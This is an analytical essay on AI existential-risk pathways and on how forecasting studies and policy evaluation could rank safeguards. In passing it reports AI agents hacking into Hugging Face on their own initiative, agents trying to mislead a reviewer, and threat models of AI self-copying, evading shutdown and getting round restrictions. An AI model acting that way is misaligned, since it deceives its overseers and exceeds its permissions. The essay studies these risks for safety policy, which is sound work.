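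She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and because nobody trusts official information, governments can't restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No superintelligence is involved, and each of the earlier problems looked manageable on its own.

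A simple model shows why resilience helps more than any single safeguard on this route. Suppose society relies on five systems, such as electricity and finance, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of becoming fragile. If a large shock causes permanent collapse whenever at least three are fragile, the chance of collapse after such a shock is 50 per cent. Making one system completely secure lowers that to 31 per cent. Building enough spare capacity to survive with three fragile systems lowers it to 19 per cent. But this result depends on the systems being independent. If all five always became fragile together, that spare capacity would not help, and it would be better to tackle the common cause.

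One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Both points are good evidence that damage spreads, but not that it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic. Her scenario is therefore more convincing as a route to a global catastrophe than to an existential one. She also concedes that researchers don't yet have good methods for estimating how such harms combine or recognising when they are near a critical threshold.

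For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She thinks governments could combine the two.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) also starts from AI that already exists, but examines how it affects dangers that don't come from AI. An AI arms race could raise tensions between nuclear powers and make a first strike more likely. Social media algorithms that spread false information could make the public less willing to accept vaccines or quarantine in a pandemic. AI surveillance could help a global tyranny stay in power indefinitely.

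This magnification matters more when the original danger is larger. On the estimates by Toby Ord that McAleese used, dangers such as nuclear war and climate change total about 0.3 per cent over a century, so AI that doubled them all would add 0.3 percentage points. Making engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers (about 8 per cent) a tenth more likely would add 0.8 points. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give good reasons to include such effects in a model. But they note that AI could also help people deal with these dangers, and they don't try to estimate the net effect, so their paper doesn't show that AI makes the other dangers worse overall.

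### When society stops needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that requires neither a disaster nor an AI that disobeys. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to function. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend.

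Governments similarly depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less reason to listen to its people. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

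If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that insist on using people will lose to those that don't. This could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. People could remain comfortable for a long time while losing their influence, and in the worst case AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and food. Investment income might not protect them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting out rich.

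Success in alignment could even speed this up, since a company will hand more decisions to a system it trusts. But some of the remedies also depend on alignment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI "delegates" that would faithfully represent people's interests and keep pace with other AI systems. These delegates would be useless if they weren't reliable. On this route, alignment research may help or harm, depending on what people use the aligned systems for.

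Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Requiring human oversight of important decisions would preserve some influence, but the expense would tempt companies to evade the rule. If only one country did this, it might fall behind less scrupulous ones. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

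*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work on this route has to happen downstream of AI development, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met. Social resilience is most clearly a candidate for the main factor on this route.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described, because they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or their say in politics tend to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. The European Union's labour protections and welfare systems may also help it absorb job losses that would cause serious conflict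 elsewhere.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which the whole world drifts smoothly towards the same end. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect AI surveillance and automated police to make protest less effective. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, while the screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed them. These examples suggest that strikes and votes will achieve more before AI replaces most workers and officials than afterwards. Conflict could also be dangerous, and Jedlička expects that the worst disruption may come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI.

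### Where people could still intervene

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely because the AI would have to pass several "checkpoints" at which people could intervene. Governments would probably have to give it control of weapons of mass destruction before it could kill on a vast scale. Someone would also have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the construction of data centres before it could survive without people. Until then, they argue, a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

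An AI could perhaps manipulate people into building what it needed. Richards and colleagues argue that the best defence is to deal with the manipulation that already happens, through education and better software, as organisations do with fraudulent emails.

The physical obstacles make a sudden takeover harder than some stories suggest. But a checkpoint is useful only if people recognise it and are willing to stop. Richards and colleagues see the automation of the economy as a series of chances to intervene, while Kulveit and colleagues see the same steps as the way people lose control, because each step is profitable for whoever takes it. The Hugging Face break-in was a small example of a missed checkpoint. OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue. An AI that needed human workers might also keep them alive without leaving them in charge.

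The checkpoints offer even less protection against the danger Nielsen describes, because an attacker with an engineered virus doesn't need automated mines or an army's cooperation. Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of AI could kill enormous numbers of people, but their argument is about rogue superintelligence, so it can't rule out extinction by this route.

They also argue that attention is limited, and that laws meant to prevent extinction may get in the way of laws against present harms. For example, restrictions on releasing models openly could reduce transparency and help a few companies become monopolies. They would rather address surveillance, manipulation and AI's effect on jobs. Kasirzadeh also wants more work on these problems, because she thinks they could add up to an existential catastrophe. People can therefore agree on a policy even if they disagree about whether the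 risk it addresses is existential.

### Comparing the four candidates

The table below gives the likely direction of each candidate's effect. It leaves out competitive races and organisational failure, which act through the other routes.

| Route | Alignment research | Company conduct | Government limits | Social resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes power | Lowers risk: AI has safer goals | Lowers risk: better testing and containment | Lower risk: more time, or no such system | Lowers risk slightly: AI is easier to switch off |
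| Misuse | Mixed: more refusals, but dangerous AI may come sooner | Lowers risk: models are harder to steal or misuse | Lower risk: fewer people get dangerous models | Lowers risk: DNA screening, vaccines, emergency supplies |
| Accumulating harms | Lowers risk slightly: fewer faulty systems | Lowers risk: less manipulation, better security | Mixed: slower disruption, but perhaps more surveillance | Lowers risk: society can recover from shocks |
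| Gradual disempowerment | Mixed: loyal delegates, but faster replacement of people | Lowers risk slightly: rivals may replace people anyway | Mixed: can protect human roles, but may concentrate power | Lowers risk: people keep income and influence |
| Other dangers that AI magnifies | Little effect: the AI may already be obedient | Lowers risk: less spread of false information | Mixed: treaties ease tension, one-sided limits may add to it | Lowers risk: better response to any disaster |

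No candidate has a strong, clearly helpful effect on every route, so choosing a main one requires a view about how the risk divides between them. The calculation is easiest with two groups, misaligned AI and everything else. Suppose the most that people could realistically achieve with each candidate is as follows (the figures are only illustrative):

| Candidate | Cut in risk from misaligned AI | Cut in risk from all other routes |
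|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 50% | 0% |
| Company conduct | 30% | 10% |
| Government limits | 40% | 20% |
| Social resilience | 5% | 30% |

If misaligned AI accounts for a share m of the total risk, each candidate's overall effect is m times the first figure plus (1 − m) times the second. If m is one half, government limits would cut the total risk by 30 per cent, research by 25, company conduct by 20 and resilience by 17.5.

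On these figures, which factor matters most depends on how much of the risk one attributes to misaligned AI. Research comes first if that share is more than two thirds, resilience if it is less than about 22 per cent, and government limits in between, although they are not the best remedy for either group of routes. Company conduct never comes first, because government limits do better against both groups. Someone who ranked it first would have to argue that companies could realistically achieve more than governments.

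These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If political resistance halved what government limits could achieve, research would come first when misaligned AI accounted for more than 40 per cent of the total risk, and resilience would come first below that share. Government limits would never come first. If Nielsen is right that alignment work makes other routes more dangerous, and it raises their risk by a tenth, research would rank above government limits at their original strength only when misaligned AI accounted for more than 75 per cent of the total risk, instead of 67.

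## What expert forecasts reveal about the factors

The percentages in that comparison were invented, and people who study AI risk might be able to supply better ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts useful, has come close to asking for them in two studies. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned interviews with 24 people, about events that would change their estimate of the risk from AI, into 75 forecasting questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) had 22 people who disagreed about the risk look for the questions that divided them.

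The researchers collected most of the data in 2023, before the break-ins and pauses of 2026. All eight forecasters who scored the questions in *Conditional Trees* had also taken part in the other study, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How to score a question

Both studies rank questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk at r and gives an event a probability of p. They would raise or lower their estimate to r₁ if the event happened and to r₀ if it didn't. The value of information is then

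p × D(r₁, r) + (1 − p) × D(r₀, r),

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the answer leaves the estimate where it was.

The answer to the best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. That question's value is −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the forecaster's probability of catastrophe, and the researchers express the value of other questions as a percentage of this maximum. Without this scaling, every question would look worthless to someone who is nearly sure that humanity will survive.

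Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 20 per cent. She sees a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, she would put the risk at 28 per cent, and otherwise at 15.7 per cent. D is about 0.018 for the first answer and 0.006 for the second. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each answer, which is 0.0104. The maximum is 0.50, so the question scores 2.1 per cent. Few questions in either study scored higher.

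An event scores high only if it is both fairly likely and surprising enough to change someone's mind. The score doesn't show whether the event would raise or lower the risk.

### What eight forecasters found informative

*Conditional Trees* draws on interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events over a year or two). The experts were recruited through personal recommendations, and 13 of them saw a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100.

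Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on the questions. The researchers then picked a small set for a longer survey in July 2023, with about 20 minutes for each question, and later added others, including popular ones from forecasting websites. Eleven experts each answered a few questions, so only four to six scored any one question. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25 per cent and the experts put it at 16.8 per cent.

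The table gives some of the average scores, as percentages of the maximum.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, money or housing by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
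| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively by 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
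| OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment by mid-2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |
| The United States restricts computing capacity by 2050 | 0.13% | Not asked |

The samples are too small to rank the factors, even though deaths caused by AI scored highest and limits on computing scored near the bottom. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the average scores of any two questions within either group's sets for 2030 or for 2050–2070. The 3.55 per cent for AI that shuts people out of ordinary life depends mostly on one superforecaster, who thought the event had a 0.5 per cent chance but would raise the risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent. That person's score was 25 per cent of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5 per cent. In the quick round two months earlier, the same person's answers to the same question gave a score of only 1.8 per cent.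 One strong opinion also accounts for much of the 6.34 per cent for deaths caused by AI.

Several questions combine factors that a policymaker would want to separate. Experts gave their second-highest score to a future in which companies spend heavily, alignment is difficult and politicians neglect safety. That future offers reasons to favour both research and regulation, but the score doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The question about AI shutting people out has a similar problem. It would resolve positively if a government used perfectly obedient AI to keep 5 per cent of its citizens from voting, which has little to do with alignment.

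Whether an event raises or lowers people's estimates of the risk can depend on how they picture it. If no aligned, highly capable AI exists by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimates by half, presumably because they imagine capable systems that nobody has aligned. The superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the event as a sign that no highly capable AI existed, aligned or not.

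In early 2024, seven superforecasters also considered combinations of four high-scoring events. Their average estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times as high if AI killed a million people, shut many others out of ordinary life and sought power, and if extinction-level pathogens were feasible. It would fall to 0.3 times its previous level if none of the four events happened. Few studies have tried to measure how such developments combine, but this one again relies on very few people, two of whom had raised their estimates about fourfold since the main survey.

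### Why the two camps stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their study in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were concerned about AI, and eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing in an online forum and on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the concerned and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap well.

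One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between opposing forecasters was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a test. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap for the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

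This disappointing result is partly a matter of arithmetic, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't coherently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it at 1 per cent or above. The study also measured the effect of only one question at a time, and several surprising answers together might change minds more. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that it doesn't know how strongly the answers are correlated, so the separate effects can't simply be added.

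Among questions about 2030, the concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk (2.43 per cent of the maximum). The sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster raised their estimate to at least 5 per cent (1.15 per cent). Both groups would therefore learn most from a change of opinion among people they already trusted. Such changes are good indicators because researchers and forecasters would presumably have reasons for them, but persuading researchers to lower their estimates would not itself make AI safer.

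After that, the concerned group cared mostly about alignment and war, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful behaviour. A declared war between major powers scored 2.04 per cent with the concerned group, more than any AI policy in the study. The group's median estimate of the risk would be 40 per cent after such a war and about 19 per cent without one. This gives some support to the idea that diplomacy not directly about AI could affect the risk, though a world in which major powers go to war is probably worse in other ways too.

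The participants' explanations are in some ways more useful than the scores. The camps disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Research could change how often AI develops dangerous goals, and companies and governments could change how well society responds. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave policy responses as the reason. One lowered their estimate from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because coordination and a slowdown had come to seem more likely. That explanation is closer to a judgement about a factor than any of the scores, but it comes from one person.

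We can learn little about gradual disempowerment from either study. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and *Conditional Trees* counted only a near-total loss of population. Both would count a society as a success if its people survived but had no influence. Measures that preserve people's income and political power were therefore unlikely to look important. When participants considered a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

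### Questions that events have begun to answer

Some of these questions seemed far from resolving in 2023 but no longer do. Whether they have resolved depends on their exact criteria, which are sometimes much easier to meet than their titles suggest.

The question about deceptive AI has probably resolved positively. It does so if, for example, a leading company publicly reports that an advanced system it created behaved deceptively, or did something equivalent. Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, described earlier, included eight cases in which an agent tried to mislead the reviewer who approved its methods. Superforecasters had put the chance of a positive resolution by 2030 at 32 per cent, and experts had put it at 66 per cent.

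The superforecasters had also expected that a positive answer would roughly triple their estimates of existential risk. Eight attempts to fool a reviewer seem unlikely to have that effect. The superforecasters may have been picturing something closer to the short summary in *Conditional Trees*, which mentions a costly incident. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly worry that people who think AI is dangerous may imagine a question resolving in an alarming way, while sceptics imagine it resolving on a technicality.

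The question about power-seeking AI is close to resolving. It resolves yes if developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million to develop, after the system has shown one of several behaviours, including hacking on its own initiative. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that behaviour. OpenAI then paused training and later shelved a different model, but neither step is clearly an attempt to disable or destroy the system responsible. The superforecasters gave a yes resolution by 2050 a 38 per cent chance. On a similar question in the other study, with a $10 million threshold and a 2030 deadline, the median sceptic said 5 per cent and the median concerned participant 30 per cent. The concerned group's forecast looks better so far, although one near miss is weak evidence about who is right about 2100.

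The break-in doesn't settle METR's question about self-copying AI, because an evaluator would first have to conclude that models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics gave that a 1 per cent chance by the end of 2030, and the concerned group gave it 25 per cent. Amodei warned of something very similar, a swarm that could build a lasting network of hijacked computers within a year.

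Policy has moved less. Participants in the 2023 study forecast whether, by 2030, the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The White House accord doesn't meet that condition because it is voluntary. Participants also considered an international safety organisation with American and Chinese members and a budget of more than $20 million. The dialogue that the two countries announced in 2026 is a step towards such an organisation but isn't backed by one.

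The export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models don't meet the condition in the question about restricting computing capacity either, since they limited access to models and not the amount of computing anyone could have. That condition is unusually easy to meet, because any legal limit on the computing available to a company would count, even one imposed by a local government. The question's score of 0.13 per cent therefore doesn't show what a worldwide cap on AI training would do.

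### Learning of a treaty and imposing one

Asking forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if a policy is adopted may not reveal the policy's effect, even if the question is perfectly worded. Suppose the policy is a treaty to limit AI. Half of the possible worlds are dangerous, and in those the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent without a treaty and 20 per cent with one. In the other half, the risk is 1 per cent either way. Governments are more likely to act when they see danger, so they sign a treaty in 60 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 10 per cent of the safe ones.

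Out of 100 such worlds, the numbers would be:

| | Worlds with a treaty | Worlds without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30, each with 20% risk | 20, each with 40% risk |
| Safe | 5, each with 1% risk | 45, each with 1% risk |
| Average risk | 17.3% | 13.0% |

A forecaster who hears that governments have signed the treaty should raise their estimate of the risk, because the news makes it much more likely that the world is dangerous. Someone reading the survey might conclude from the higher estimate that treaties do harm.

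Suppose somebody could impose the treaty in all 100 worlds. The risk would be 20 per cent in half of them and 1 per cent in the rest, an average of 10.5 per cent. If nobody signed it anywhere, the average would be 20.5 per cent. The treaty therefore almost halves the average risk, even though learning that it had been signed would raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk.

The treaty question would also score low, because by the formula above its value of information is about 0.4 per cent of the maximum. That is lower than the value for several events in the table that nobody would propose as policies. If governments signed the treaty in about 42 per cent of the dangerous worlds instead of 60, the bad news and the good effect would cancel almost exactly. The question would then score close to zero, even though imposing the treaty would still cut the risk from 20.5 to 10.5 per cent.

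In both studies, a forecast can link an event to lower risk even if the event itself would not reduce the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to estimate the risk assuming that an event had happened. They think most participants took into account what the event would reveal about the world, and they say the answers therefore don't show whether the event itself would help. They give the example of regulations that reduce risk but pass only because AI has become alarming. In *Conditional Trees*, the links between events did not have to be causal.

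Here are the concerned group's median answers about some events that people might try to bring about by 2030:

| Event | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A widely accepted solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |
| A six-month pause | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 0.27% |
| A fall in AI investment | 12% | 10% | 25.8% | 0.67% |
| A safety organisation that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 0.71% |
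| AI regulation | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 0.44% |
| Compulsory testing in the US | 80% | 21% | 21% | 0% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not match any one person's views. The researchers calculated the risks without the event from the participants' other answers.)

This is the closest either study comes to ranking what people could do. It doesn't fairly compare alignment research, which appears to come first, with a pause, because governments could order a pause but researchers can only hope to solve alignment. How far people can change a factor matters here as much as the factor's effect, so a fair comparison would need the probability that more research would solve alignment, which nobody estimated.

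The pause's score may be distorted in the opposite direction from the treaty's. The concerned participants may have thought that a world able to agree on a pause would also be more careful in other ways, which would make pausing look more effective than it is. The scores don't show whether compulsory testing got a zero because these participants considered it useless, or because they thought it would help but would be introduced mainly in worlds where AI had become frightening.

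The pause scores low partly because it is unlikely. Value of information weights an event by how likely it is to happen anyway, which makes sense for someone deciding which news to follow. But a campaigner wants to know how far a campaign could raise that probability.

### How to ask about interventions

A survey meant to guide policy should ask people to compare the same world with and without the policy. For the treaty, the question could be: "Suppose a random draw decides whether this treaty takes effect in 2030. What is the risk by 2100 if it does, and if it doesn't?" The imaginary draw stops people from treating the treaty as a sign of danger. In the example, the correct answers would be 10.5 and 20.5 per cent.

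The researchers would have to say what the treaty limits, who must obey it and what happens without it. They should also tell respondents to hold everything before the treaty fixed but to include its consequences, such as slower AI development.

Respondents should then estimate how much a particular actor's effort would change the chance that the policy is adopted. If a campaign made the treaty 10 percentage points more likely in every world, it would lower the average risk by one point, since the treaty helps only in the dangerous half. Asking which actor is most responsible for preventing a catastrophe would not produce this estimate, and many people would name whoever they think ought to act.

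McCaslin and colleagues describe something similar as a separate stage of forecasting, in which experts and skilled forecasters predict which policies would most reduce a risk and what they might cost. Such a survey would avoid confusing evidence about a risk with influence over it, but its accuracy would still depend on how well people can make these estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, forecasters often struggled at first to give logically consistent answers, and most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of two years or less. Separate estimates for misaligned AI, misuse and gradual disempowerment would help, because two people who estimate the same overall effect for a treaty may expect it to prevent different catastrophes.

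## What observation could and could not settle

People who disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe can't rely on waiting to see who was right, as they could with next year's inflation. Such a catastrophe has never happened, could happen at most once, and might leave nobody to study it.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the level of risk too. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Humanity's chance of getting through ten years is 90 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. Ten safe years should therefore lower that person's probability that the risk is 1 per cent only from 50 to 48 per cent.

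The outcome would be an even poorer guide to which factor mattered. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But there will be only one outcome to observe, and if it is good, nobody could tell from it whether people had improved the odds or been lucky.

### Whether science can see the risk at all

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, argue that the danger may be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real. They start from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. They consider an extreme version, in which an AI pursuing almost any stated goal without limit would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true and ask how anyone could find out.

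Nobody should run the direct experiment on whether AI poses an existential risk unless they are already confident that it doesn't. Less direct experiments usually require powerful AI, and building it adds to any risk there is. Researchers therefore also need theory, which means finding a simplified model they can analyse.

Kovarik and colleagues compare this to an argument about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's argument, however precise it is. To test it, a model has to include whatever the argument depends on, though it can be wrong about many other things.

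The argument for extinction builds on the difficulty of specifying human values and the usefulness of resources for almost any goal. It adds that people would not survive if an AI took enough of the world apart, and that restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that an informative model must meet five conditions:

- Its designers chose it mainly because it represents reality reasonably well.
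- It does not treat the things people care about as simple labels. A model in which the AI chooses between actions called "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty.
- The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcome in the model represents human extinction.
- The AI has at least one way around its restrictions, such as manipulating people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using an effect its designers did not foresee.

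For a rigorous proof, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategy. They can do this for some versions of poker, which has almost none of the five features, but nobody can do it for the real world, which has all five. Each feature makes a model more complicated, so a model with all five may be too complicated to analyse.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have proved that AI will or won't kill everyone. But "invisible" is too strong for much of what people want to know. Few sciences could meet a standard that requires proof of the best possible strategy, and Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model failing only this test could still be useful for experiments. They also say that researchers might make progress by dividing the question into smaller problems. Since companies are already building powerful AI for commercial reasons, researchers can learn a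 lot from existing systems without building more dangerous ones.

Ranking the candidate choices doesn't require a proof of that kind. Researchers can learn whether a law makes companies test for longer, and whether the longer tests find more faults, without seeing a catastrophe. They still can't tell how many percentage points finding more faults would take off the chance of extinction.

### Predictions that would separate the candidates

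An observation helps to rank the candidates only if their supporters expect different results. If a result has an 80 per cent chance under one theory and a 20 per cent chance under its rival, someone who thought the two theories equally likely should become 80 per cent confident in the first after seeing that result. If the chance under the rival is 70 per cent, their confidence should rise only from 50 to 53 per cent.

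Researchers could take an alignment training method that works on today's models, apply it unchanged to the next two generations, and record how much of each known fault it removes. The best methods from Anthropic's automated researchers also worked on larger models, but a larger model may differ less from the original than a new generation would.

The result would help show which of Anthropic's three scenarios is closest to the truth. If the method keeps working unchanged, companies' willingness to use it matters more than extra research, so good news about alignment would not always support the view that alignment research is the main factor. If the method fails but researchers can repair it with, say, twice the effort, the case for research is strongest. If each generation needs a hundred times the effort of the last, limits on AI look more promising.

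A run of successes on weaker models would also leave open an important dispute between the optimists and Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to behave well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. Both sides therefore predict these early successes, so an early failure would be more informative.

Comparing companies under equal competitive pressure would test whether executives have real freedom over safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams in the same position choose the same level of safety. If executives have real freedom, companies with similar AI models, customers and funding should instead differ in how long they test, how fast they investigate alarms and how often they delay a release.

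No two frontier developers are in exactly the same position, so a change of chief executive at one developer might be a better test. The person changes while the competition stays much the same. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 put the same managers under new pressure from shareholders, which is roughly the reverse. If its delays become rarer, that would suggest pressure matters more than the people in charge, though one company can't establish a rule.

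These comparisons need facts that outsiders rarely have. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's six-week delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for training or will see the new one. The author still believes that the date moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the delay may not explain the rise, but investors did not treat it as a serious loss. A delay that investors barely mind is weak evidence of what a company would sacrifice for safety.

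The delay is a better test of whether rivals copy a pause or exploit it. Other companies should postpone similar training or adopt Anthropic's new security standard if its example matters, but use the six weeks to catch up if competition dominates. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. Thezvi likes this approach but worries that some recruits name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts staff.

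Even if a rival slows down, it may not be copying anyone. According to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, OpenAI restarted training its most powerful models on 1 October, after a pause. On 23 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in its internal system. If OpenAI slows down this winter, it may be doing so to fix those weaknesses. Companies could make the test much clearer by giving their training schedules in advance to an outside evaluator, who could then see which plans changed after a rival's announcement.

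Social resilience is the easiest candidate to test directly, because people can switch AI off for a day. A hospital or power company could hold a yearly drill to see whether its staff can still run essential services without it. If society is gradually losing control, recovery should take longer each time, and managers should become less willing to hold the drill. The weeks in 2026 when Anthropic suspended two of its models were an unplanned test of this kind, but a mild one, since other companies' models were still available.

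### Before and after a law

Governments may want to know whether places with mandatory audits have fewer serious AI incidents. Suppose one country makes audits compulsory and its serious incidents fall from 20 a year to 12. Some of that fall may have had another cause, because AI systems may have become safer everywhere. An analyst would therefore look at a similar country without the law. If incidents there fell from 20 to 16, the law's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls (8 − 4), or 4 fewer incidents a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two countries would have followed the same trend without the law.

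The method works poorly when a few companies serve every market. A company that has to audit a model for one country will probably sell the same audited model in the other. Incidents would then fall to 12 in both, and the estimated effect would be zero even though the law had prevented incidents in both countries. The method would instead overestimate the effect if the company kept its riskiest model out of the country that requires audits and sold it in the other, because the law would have moved those incidents rather than prevented them.

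Better reporting can also make a successful law look like a failure. If companies reported a quarter of 20 incidents before the law and three quarters of 12 after it, the official count would rise from 5 to 9 even though there were 8 fewer incidents. This could easily happen in New York once the RAISE Act's reporting rule takes effect.

Comparisons within a company avoid some of these problems. For example, if auditors check a company's computer security but not its handling of users' personal data, and the audits work, security incidents should fall faster than privacy incidents. The company might neglect privacy to satisfy the auditors, so an analyst would have to check that the gap did not come from privacy getting worse. Analysts could also compare companies just above and just below the size at which a law applies, but there are very few frontier developers and most are well above any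 likely threshold.

### What investigators can learn from accidents

With so few companies to compare, it makes sense to study each accident closely. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers use for other safety-critical systems. It describes an organisation as a control loop in which a controller, such as a company's staff, gives commands to a system that contains AI. Sensors send back information, and the controller relies on a mental picture of how the system works.

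Control can fail in four ways. The controller may omit a necessary command, give an unnecessary one, give one at the wrong time, or keep one in force for too long or too short a time. This can happen even if every part of the system works as designed.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chats, rather than on real accidents. But it would readily apply to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June, so at least one sensor worked. The missing command was to stop the evaluation, and the staff were wrong about what the agents might do.

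After an accident, people tend to fix whatever set it off, which Barrett and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, call a mistake. Defences often weaken over time as people become complacent, until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Investigators should therefore ask why the organisation let its defences weaken.

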